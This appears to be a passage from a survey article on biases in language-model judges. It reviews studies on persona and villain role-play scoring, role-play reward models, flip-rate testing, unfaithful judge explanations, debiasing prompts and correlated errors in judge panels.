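The researchers selected this single pair because the judges disagreed about it, so it can't show how often judges make this choice. The prompt also greeted a persona without assigning it, so a judge could reasonably decide that an assistant should correct the mistake. That reasoning doesn't apply in a role-play evaluation, where the persona is assigned, but a judge that gives a lot of weight to honesty about being an AI may still apply the same priority. Although this priority is useful for grading accuracy, it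 is harmful when the judge is grading persona fidelity.

### Villains

Much of the concern about models' inability to play unpleasant people comes from *Too Good to be Bad*, a November 2025 study by researchers at Tencent and Sun Yat-Sen University. They selected 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had models play them in scenes from the books. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, scored highest on villains at 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48. The researchers attribute the decline to safety training.

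Language models did the scoring. They listed every inconsistency in a portrayal and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was then

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *M* is the highest single severity and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two lapses, of severity 2 and 3, over six turns would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1. The paper does not name the judge or report a comparison with human ratings.

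A judge that gives a bonus for warmth, like the one in the invented example, could produce the same decline by itself. The bonus would not have to be large, because the biggest drop, 0.43 points between flawed heroes and egoists, is less than the deduction for one extra minor lapse. A character would also lose about that much by speaking three fewer turns, and the paper does not report turn counts for the four levels.

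The results for individual traits fit the safety explanation only loosely. Negative traits such as "manipulative" had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones. Yet among the ten most common traits, "loyal" had the highest penalty at every moral level. Among villains, loyal characters had a penalty of 3.74 and cruel ones 3.33, although only 23 villains were loyal. Each character has several traits, so a penalty attributed to one may be due to another.

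Some of the failure seems to come from the role-playing models rather than the judge. In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats. The character profiles stress manipulation and strategy, so a reader can see that the shouting is a poor portrayal. The drop in score from flawed heroes to egoists also varied between models. It was 0.65 for Qwen3-Max and 0.24 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.1. A judge that was only biased against selfish characters would have lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

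Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, found a similar pattern by a different method. GPT-4o labelled the traits that appeared in models' essays, posts and conversations, and the models had trouble expressing antagonistic and unconscientious personas consistently. Labelling leaves less room for a judge's preferences than grading does. The researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand and found a kappa of 0.68, but this figure combines all the categories, so it doesn't rule out that GPT-4o misses antagonism, just as one small model missed low agreeableness in the *PACIFIC* data.

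Scoring the novels' original dialogue with the same judge could help separate the two explanations. If the judge also scores the original villains lower than the original heroes, that difference comes from the judge or the scoring formula. Subtracting that difference from the models' decline would give a fairer estimate of how much worse they are at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* reports no such test, so the decline it reports is best read as the combined effect of actor and judge, in unknown proportions.

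### Reward models for role-play

Developers who want to train a better actor often use a reward model, a model that gives each reply a number and has learned to do so from human choices. In the standard method, the probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

Pr(1 preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards and σ is the same function that turns a total into a probability in the logistic model of a judge. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The actor then learns to produce replies with high rewards.

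*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on pairs of replies to the same conversation. Human annotators had chosen the better reply in each pair, and guessing would match their choice half the time. The benchmark covers seven abilities, including role consistency, storytelling, safety and how engaging a reply is.

| Correct choices (%) | All seven abilities | Role consistency |
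|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 88.3 | 80.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| CharacterRM, an earlier role-play model | 61.1 | 56.3 |

GPT-5 recognised which reply followed instructions 82% of the time, but scored only slightly above 60% on safety and engagement. RoleRM, which Ding and colleagues trained to judge role-play, beat the best general reward model by almost 18 points, even though it is a small model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

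For its training data, annotators ranked five candidate replies to the same turn. The researchers tried three ways of turning these rankings into pairs. When they paired only neighbouring replies, such as second against third, training never stabilised, perhaps because the differences were too small and the rankings too noisy. Comparing the best and worst replies with the rest worked better, as did using every possible pair. Removing the rankings that annotators disagreed about made training even more stable.

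Training for role-play therefore helped here, but not in PersonaEval. The Doubao and Llama models had learned to write a character's lines, while RoleRM learned from people's comparisons of such lines, which is much closer to a judge's task.

RoleRM also had an advantage over its competitors. Its annotators used the same list of abilities that defines the benchmark, and some of its training conversations came from the same public collections, though not from the test portions. RoleRM had therefore already been trained on the standard that GPT-5 had to infer. It is not known whether RoleRM would do as well under another team's definition of good role-play.

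Role consistency, the ability closest to persona fidelity, was RoleRM's weakest, at 80.3%. The published percentages imply that RoleRM got 57 of about 71 pairs right in that category, so the score is uncertain by around 9 points either way. The benchmark also includes only pairs in which annotators found one reply better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. Real candidates often involve a trade-off, such as a reply that is truer to a cold character but less engaging to read. The benchmark doesn't test how the reward model weighs the criteria in those cases.

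## Testing a judge for bias

Researchers found most of the biases described so far with one kind of experiment. They take texts that a judge has graded, change a trait that should not affect the grade, have the judge grade the texts again, and count how many verdicts change. Anyone who relies on a judge can run the same test on their own texts, though the count is easy to misread.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tests for bias with four kinds of change: rewriting a response, adding distracting information to the prompt, reordering the responses, and giving the author a social identity. Adding distracting information or reordering the responses leaves their wording unchanged, so a different verdict can't reflect a change in quality. Testing the effect of length, tone or formatting requires rewriting the response, which may also make it better or worse.

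### Flip rate, robustness rate and ordinary inconsistency

The two basic measures are

flip rate = (verdicts that change) / (all verdicts compared)

robustness rate = 1 − flip rate

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers. Reformatting one answer in each pair as a list changes 36 verdicts, so the flip rate is 18% and the robustness rate is 82%. But 16 verdicts, or 8%, also change when the judge compares the original pairs a second time. The list format therefore accounts for about 10 of the 18 percentage points. With 200 pairs, that estimate has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

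Simple subtraction slightly understates the effect, because random error sometimes reverses a change that the format caused. If there are only two possible verdicts and the random errors are independent of the format, the share of preferences that the format reverses is

*b* = (*f* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*)

where *f* is the flip rate and *r* is the rate of change between identical runs. Here *b* is 0.10 / 0.84, or 12%.

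The flip rate doesn't show direction, so the net shift is worth reporting too. If 28 of the 36 flips went towards the list and 8 went against it, the net shift is 20 verdicts, or 10 points, the same result as the subtraction.

The baseline has to come from the same set-up as the test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of trials on average, but the order of the responses varied at random, so some of that is position bias. Two runs will also disagree more often than this figure suggests, because a judge that gives its minority verdict 14% of the time will disagree with itself in 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%, of pairs of runs. Kim and colleagues repeated both the normal and the reversed version of their rubrics, since a judge may be less consistent with one version than with the other. A low baseline does not show that a judge is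 unbiased, because Norman and colleagues found that a highly repeatable judge can still have a strong position bias.

### CALM and its twelve biases

Ye and colleagues automated the experiment in a framework called CALM, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. CALM tests for 12 biases. Five concern the responses: their order, length and emotional tone, invented citations, and faulty reasoning. Another five concern information presented with the responses: the name of the model that supposedly wrote a response, a claim that most people prefer it, an irrelevant remark, the author's social identity, and a note that the response is a revision. The other two are self-preference and the effect of telling the judge to reason step by step.

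GPT-4o made the edits that required rewriting, with separate instructions for each bias. To test for length bias, for example, it expanded an answer without going beyond the original's scope. The researchers used pairs in which one answer was clearly better, so that the edit was unlikely to change which answer was better.

For most of the biases, the judge gives three verdicts on each pair: one on the original, one on the original again, and one on the edited version. The robustness rate compares the first verdict with the third. The consistency rate compares the first with the second. Subtracting robustness from consistency gives the changes beyond ordinary inconsistency, in percentage points:

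| Judge | Length | Emotional tone | Order | Majority opinion | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.8 | 19.4 | 34.0 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.5 | 33.7 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 29.9 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| GLM-4 | 8.3 | 29.1 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.7 | 33.9 | 8.3 | 30.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 11.0 | 34.3 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 12.5 |

As with the reversed scales, the subtraction can change which judge looks better. In the order test, Claude 3.5 had a higher robustness rate than GPT-4 Turbo, 83.2% to 81.8%. But GPT-4 Turbo was less consistent to begin with, so reordering added only 3.8 percentage points of change, compared with 8.3 for Claude. The last two columns are less certain because their tests used 150 pairs, while the consistency rate seems to come from a larger set of 439.

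Emotional tone had the largest effect on five of the six judges, which mostly became less favorable to the emotional answer. This may not be a bias, because a sensible judge might mark down writing like that in one example, which says that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and that this "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality".

All six judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

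### Looking for biases that nobody listed

Testing a judge against a fixed list of biases can only find the biases on that list. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. It starts with seven known biases and has a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite the worse answer in each pair so that it displays one of them. The judge then compares the pair and explains its choice. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the large model reads these explanations and proposes new biases.

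To test a proposed bias, the large model rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to display it. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten answers than on the originals, the bias is added to the list. The cycle runs up to four times.

Lai and colleagues tested seven small open models and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. On average, the rewrites raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points.

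The counts probably include false discoveries, because any rise in errors, however small, counts as a bias. Rewriting hundreds of answers will change some verdicts whatever the rewrite does. If a harmless rewrite is as likely to raise the error rate as to lower it, half the harmless proposals will pass. The judge with 48 biases, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was wrong 48.6% of the time even on the original pairs, so it was close to guessing.

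Answer length may also affect the judge. On a second benchmark, the rewritten answers were about 30% longer than the originals, and Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewrites back to the original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Mistral 7B's rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because some of the rise remains, but cutting the rewrites removed roughly nine-tenths of it. Cutting an answer short also damages it, which makes a wrong answer easier to reject, so this check may hide some real bias.

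The researchers also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from 6,200 rewritten pairs. They kept the pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders, then removed those in which the two answers were equivalent, which left 1,178. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of these and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%. Because the researchers chose pairs that another model had misjudged, these figures are useful for comparing judges but are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary text.

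### Stress-testing a judge on a given benchmark

A developer usually wants to know whether a specific judge and prompt work on a specific task. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation for testing this. The tool takes a benchmark and a judge, generates altered versions of the responses, and lets a person accept, edit or reject them. It then reports how often the judge gives the expected grade.

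Some alterations to a response should leave the judge's grade unchanged, such as extra spacing, a paraphrase or a longer version with the same content. Others reverse the correct label, for instance by making an acceptable response violate the rubric, so the grade should change. Grading identical copies of a response shows how much the judge's grades vary without any alteration.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table gives the judges' average results on student essays graded from 1 to 6 (Persuade) and on two safety benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no verdicts.

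| Expected grades (%) | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Changed spacing (average of three tests) | 42.5 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Correct label reversed | not tested | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Only the HarmBench results fit Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting changes lower judges' scores more than changes in wording do. On Persuade, the judges did no better on exact copies than on copies with changed spacing, so the spacing probably wasn't the problem. On FORTRESS, changing the spacing made little difference, but paraphrasing made a large one. None of these patterns is reliable, because each test used about ten texts and one text can move a judge's score by 10 points.

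The score also mixes accuracy with stability. A judge that disagreed with the expected grade from the start would fail the spacing test even if spacing had no effect on its verdict. CALM avoids this by comparing each verdict with the judge's own earlier verdict.

The human review was needed on a fourth benchmark, which consists of long records of an agent's actions. A model edited 16 of these records to insert violations, and the reviewer had to correct 14 of them, mainly because of the model's safety guardrails.

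The reversed labels matter most for fidelity, because stability alone doesn't make a judge valid. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a larger test of this kind. For each of 493 rubric requirements, one response met the requirement and another violated it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged them separately. It passed the good response and failed the bad one in 37.7% of cases, did the opposite in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives Youden's *J*, which was only 0.20 for this judge.

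### When a rewrite changes more than the trait

*RATE* (2024), a paper on reward models, rewrites each text twice to cancel out the unintended changes that rewriting introduces. Suppose a paragraph scores 7.0, the list version scores 7.8, and the list turned back into a paragraph scores 7.5. The list scores 0.8 points more than the original, but that difference includes the rewriting model's unintended improvements. Both rewrites contain such improvements, so the difference between them, 0.3, is a better estimate of the format's effect. The method assumes that the two rewrites introduce similar side effects.

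People can also check whether rewrites preserve an answer's quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven biases. Four of their edits only attached a label or note to an untouched answer. Two reworded the answer to change its length or tone, and human raters confirmed that its quality stayed the same. The seventh inserted citations, and the raters did not assess that edit. A human check needs enough ratings to show that any difference in quality is smaller than a margin set in advance, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

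Even meaningless edits can push verdicts in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (September 2026), Ryu, Lee and colleagues tested judges that look for social prejudice in a text, which is distinct from the judge's own bias. The 3,822 texts were responses to questions such as which of two employees lacked stamina, given only that one of them was exhausted by noon. The judge decided whether each response pointed to the first person, the second or neither.

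The researchers then introduced typing errors into about 30% of the words. Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people, and only 2 the other way. Its original verdicts were split fairly evenly between "neither" and a named person, so there was room for changes in both directions. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 112 and 20, and for Gemma-4-12B, 31 and 9. GPT-5.4 was close to balanced, at 30 and 24. Missing punctuation and informal spelling had similar effects on the weaker judges.

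Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must read the whole passage to conclude that it favours neither person, but needs only a surviving fragment to pick one. A judge might also simply match a legible name to one of the options. Nobody checked whether people would read the damaged passages as neutral. Still, random spelling errors can clearly cause systematic errors in the verdicts.

A bias test needs a second control in addition to identical runs. This control should edit the text in a way unrelated to the trait being tested, such as a plain paraphrase. If paraphrasing changes 12% of verdicts and list formatting changes 18%, only 6 percentage points are specific to lists. For persona fidelity, spelling needs its own test, because some characters are supposed to write badly.

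### Why asking the judge is not enough

Judges usually explain their verdicts, and reading the explanations is easier than running experiments. But the explanations often leave out what changed the verdict.

*The Silent Judge* shows this with false labels. The researchers took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. Below each pair, they added a sentence about each text, for example that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. They then swapped only the labels. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950. When the labels instead described an expert and an unknown source, swapping them shifted its choices by 18 percentage points. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any explanation.

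Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They measured how much the choice of the first text shifted when the labels were swapped, and how often the explanation referred to the label. These are the results for two kinds of label on the stories:

| Judge | Date: shift (points) | Date: mentioned (%) | Education: shift (points) | Education: mentioned (%) |
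|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Across all labels, the explanations mentioned the label 2% of the time for stories and 10% of the time for factual answers. The higher figure comes mostly from Gemma and Qwen, which mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations of factual verdicts. Mentioning the date did not make them less biased, since their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

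An explanation that mentions a label also doesn't prove that the label influenced the judge's choice. On the factual questions, Gemma referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 25% of its explanations, but the label shifted its choices by 0 points. Qwen referred to it in 46% of its explanations, and its choices shifted by 3 points.

The rates cover all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label did not change, so an honest judge could score below 100%. The prompt also asked for a brief reason and told judges of factual answers to consider correctness and clarity, which may have made other remarks less likely. A date can be a legitimate reason to distrust a factual answer, but a judge that relies on the date should give it as a reason. The judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones that reason at length might disclose more.

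A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judges pairs of equivalent summaries by the same model, with true, false or meaningless labels. Where the verdict stayed the same, the wording of the explanations still changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on the paper's scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). That is implausibly large for two explanations of one verdict, so the size of the effect is doubtful. The clearer result is that judges that answered directly almost never called unlabelled summaries a tie, although they could, and so had to give reasons for a difference that barely existed.

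Judges detect bias better when told what to look for. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 inspect prompts for bias, and both found every irrelevant remark but only about half of the cases of faulty reasoning. A judge's internal activations, where available, may be more informative than its words. Xu and colleagues used them to predict which verdicts an edit would lower. Given one affected and one unaffected case, their predictor ranked the two correctly about 82% of the time on three benchmarks it had not seen, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text.

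### A test sequence for measuring fidelity

A useful test needs texts that people have labelled for the kind of fidelity in question, including enough wrong ones. If a model is right 93% of the time, a random sample of 300 responses contains about 21 errors. A judge that caught 12 of 20 errors would have a measured specificity of 60%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 100 errors and the same catch rate, that range would narrow to between 50% and 69%. Finding 100 errors in a random sample would require labelling about 1,400 responses.

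Damaging correct texts on purpose takes less work than collecting natural errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes simple edits that change numbers, remove names or cut off the last sentences. In a summary, a changed dose or a missing warning is a realistic error. For a persona, an equivalent edit might give a curt character a friendly line. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so an evaluator should report results for the two kinds separately.

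The next step is to run the judge twice on the unaltered material to get a baseline and, in pairwise judging, a third time with the order swapped.

Next, the evaluator should use matched rewrites to test the traits that differ between the models being compared. If one model writes lists and another writes paragraphs, the evaluator should put both correct and wrong responses into both formats, have people confirm that the errors are still there, and include a plain paraphrase as a control. *BabelJudge* also has a simple test for length bias, which repeats sentences already in the response. The repetition makes the response longer and clearly no better, so a judge that prefers the longer version is making a mistake.

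Measuring a judge's pass rates separately for correct and wrong responses makes it possible to calculate how the bias affects a model's score. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct summaries written as paragraphs and 96% of those written as lists, but 30% of wrong summaries written as paragraphs and 42% of those written as lists. By the pass-rate equation, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 82% with paragraphs and about 85% with lists. A model that is right half the time scores 62.5% with paragraphs and 69% with lists, so the weaker model gains more from using lists.

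The evaluator should then calculate sensitivity and specificity for each model being judged, because a pooled figure can hide that the judge misses more of one model's errors than another's. For role-play, the evaluator should also separate the results for warm and unpleasant characters, so that opposite errors don't cancel out.

Each additional breakdown is another chance to find a bias that isn't there. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 tests of an unbiased judge will produce one false alarm on average, so a surprising result needs a second test on fresh responses. All the tests also need repeating when the judge's prompt or model changes.

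## Changing the judge or the procedure to reduce bias

Once tests show which traits sway a judge, an evaluator can change the prompt or the number of runs, switch to another judge, or keep the verdicts and adjust the final scores. Most remedies reduce one bias and leave the rest, and some strengthen a different bias.

### Judging in both orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An answer wins only if it is preferred both times, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. This prevents a fixed preference for the first position from deciding the winner, but it doesn't remove preferences for length, style or tone, because those traits don't depend on the order.

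Calling every disagreement a tie throws away information. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 70% probability of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The tie rule records a draw, while averaging the two probabilities gives 57.5% and a narrow win. Averaging requires a judge that reports probabilities.

### References, rubrics and reasoning

A reference answer helps when the judge would otherwise miss an error, as it did for GPT-4 on maths problems. It is less useful for persona fidelity, where many replies can be right. A judge may also follow a reference that is wrong.

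Chrome for Developers' guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends rubrics with detailed scoring guidelines and examples of responses that pass and fail. But *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measured how well judges' overall verdicts follow from their own scores on the separate criteria, and found that many widely used judges did not stick to the rubric. Asking about each criterion in a separate call makes a polished style less likely to raise every score, and PRISM applies a similar idea to personas. But a judge that mistakes a neat layout for accuracy can still do so when asked only about accuracy.

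Asking for reasons before the verdict gives the judge a chance to check the answers. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so reasons can affect the verdict only if they come first. Chrome for Developers considers this less important for models that already reason at length.

### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik compared nine strategies on judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta: a plain prompt, swapping the order of the answers, a five-criterion rubric, reasoning before judging, repeated runs of one judge, a panel of judges, reference answers and two combinations. The cheaper combination puts the rubric and the reasoning step into one prompt and runs it with the answers in both orders.

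The tests used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar and 375 pairs that Soumik built to isolate particular biases. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows how often the judges matched the human or reference label under the main strategies:

| Agreement (%) | Plain | Swapped | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
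| MT-Bench: Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench: GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench: Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| LLMBar: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| LLMBar: Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| LLMBar: GPT-4o | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
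| LLMBar: Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| LLMBar: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

With 20 comparisons on MT-Bench, about one would look significant by chance. In a regression, three gains remained significant after a correction for this: Claude's gains from the combination (11.5 points) and from reasoning (7.3), and Gemini Flash's gain from the combination (7.5). Under a simpler paired test, the gain from reasoning was not significant after the correction. Flash's gain from swapping (4.7 points) and Llama's gain from the combination (4.5) were significant only before the correction. Nothing significantly helped Gemini Pro or GPT-4o, although the study could not reliably detect gains below 4 or 5 points.

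Flash with the combined strategy had the highest agreement of all and cost about $0.001 per comparison, a fifteenth of what Claude cost.

Swapping lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Apart from random variation, swapping either keeps the original verdict or turns it into a tie, and every tie on LLMBar is a mistake because one answer is always better. On MT-Bench, more ties can improve agreement, because 24% of the human labels are ties and four of the five judges called a tie only 3% or 4% of the time. The gains on MT-Bench therefore provide little evidence about position bias, which was at most 0.04 for any of these judges to begin with.

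That figure is on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. On the same scale, the judges' preferences for Markdown formatting and for padded answers were much larger:

| Judge | Markdown, plain prompt | Length, plain prompt | Length, reasoning | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
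| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Judges that agreed better with people were not necessarily less biased. The combined strategy moved four of the five judges towards longer answers and left Claude's preference for Markdown at 0.73. Reasoning alone cut the Markdown preference to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and 0.49 for Claude, but it made GPT-4o favour longer answers. Each length score is based on only 50 pairs, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The runs date from April to June 2025, so newer judges may respond differently.

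The preference for Markdown could be reasonable if formatted text is easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 pairs with the same content and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only about half the pairs, so 57% is a rough benchmark. The judges' preference was weaker where formatting is less useful. For example, Gemini Pro's preference was 1.00 for maths and 0.25 for creative writing.

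### Warnings and self-criticism

*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, an October 2026 study from Capital One, tests two remedies that need only a change of prompt. One warns the judge about a particular bias before it chooses. The other, self-debiasing, has the judge choose, analyse whether the bias influenced the choice, and then reconsider. The study also includes a small external critic, a separate model trained to detect bias. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, with 500 items for each of seven biases. Averaged over the three judges, the results were:

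| Correct verdicts (%) | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Invented authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 92.5 |
| Order (% unchanged when swapped) | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |

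Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. In the exception, gpt-oss-120b's verdicts became slightly less consistent when the order changed. The paper describes the gains from warnings as consistent, but warnings improved 13 combinations and slightly worsened 7, including formatting for all three judges. Gains or losses of about a point mean little, since Claude's consistency under self-debiasing was 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6% in different experiments in the paper.

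Warnings clearly worked better than self-debiasing for only one bias, invented authority, such as a citation to a study that does not exist. Of Claude's 106 initial wrong verdicts, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. In its self-critique, Claude often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

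In the tests of authority, confidence and formatting, however, the suspicious trait was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would score very well. When Brown and colleagues warned a judge about unreliable reviews, it similarly began to ignore true notes as well as false ones. Before relying on a warning, an evaluator should also test it on correct answers that have citations.

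### Why panels keep shared errors

Suppose that each judge on a panel of three misjudges 20% of items and the majority verdict counts. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, because two judges rarely misjudge the same item. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors have a shared cause, such as a confident tone that fools every judge on the same 10% of items, while the other half remain independent.

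| Panel's error rate (%) | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 20.0 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Half of each judge's errors shared | 20.0 | 13.1 | 10.1 |

More judges eliminate almost all the independent errors, but the error rate never falls below 10%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independent. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference data sets, for example deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The majority label of 100 people counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

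*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main data set *r* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1 / *r*, which is 2.6 here.

On one data set, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because errors correlated at about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

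Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because people disagreed about many of the items. But the nine judges were also worth only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench, where the labels do not come from a human vote. Comparing a panel with its best member is also a little unfair to the panel, since finding the best member takes labelled data. The average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so a panel is still a sensible choice for someone who cannot tell which judge is best.

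More elaborate voting rules do not solve the problem. In Kohli's tests, the stable rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Even a minority veto cannot catch an error that every judge accepts. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated, but two judges may also agree because both are right. When Kohli weighted judges by how correlated their errors were, the panel improved on one data set and did worse than a simple majority on another.

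Under the plain prompt, the biases of Soumik's five judges partly cancel out for length, where they average 0.18, but not for Markdown, where they average 0.53.

Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends checking that a judge gives the same score on repeated runs, measuring its agreement with human experts after correcting for chance, and using a panel of judges, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The panel should have a separate evaluator for each criterion and at least two different models for each output. Google suggests that consensus between models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. Kohli's evidence suggests that consensus would miss a problem the models share. Repeated runs would also miss any stable bias, so the comparison with human experts is the most important of the three checks.

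Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests a target kappa of at least 0.61 for agreement between labellers. That is demanding for open-ended preferences, since even the human voters on MT-Bench fell well short of it.

### Trained judges and typed decision models

Training can teach a judge a standard that is hard to put in a prompt, as RoleRM did for role-play, but what it learns may not carry over to new cases. The critic in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* was trained to detect biases of order, length, majority opinion and tone. On three biases outside its training, the critic made the judges worse in 5 of 9 cases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order changed, despite its training on order bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

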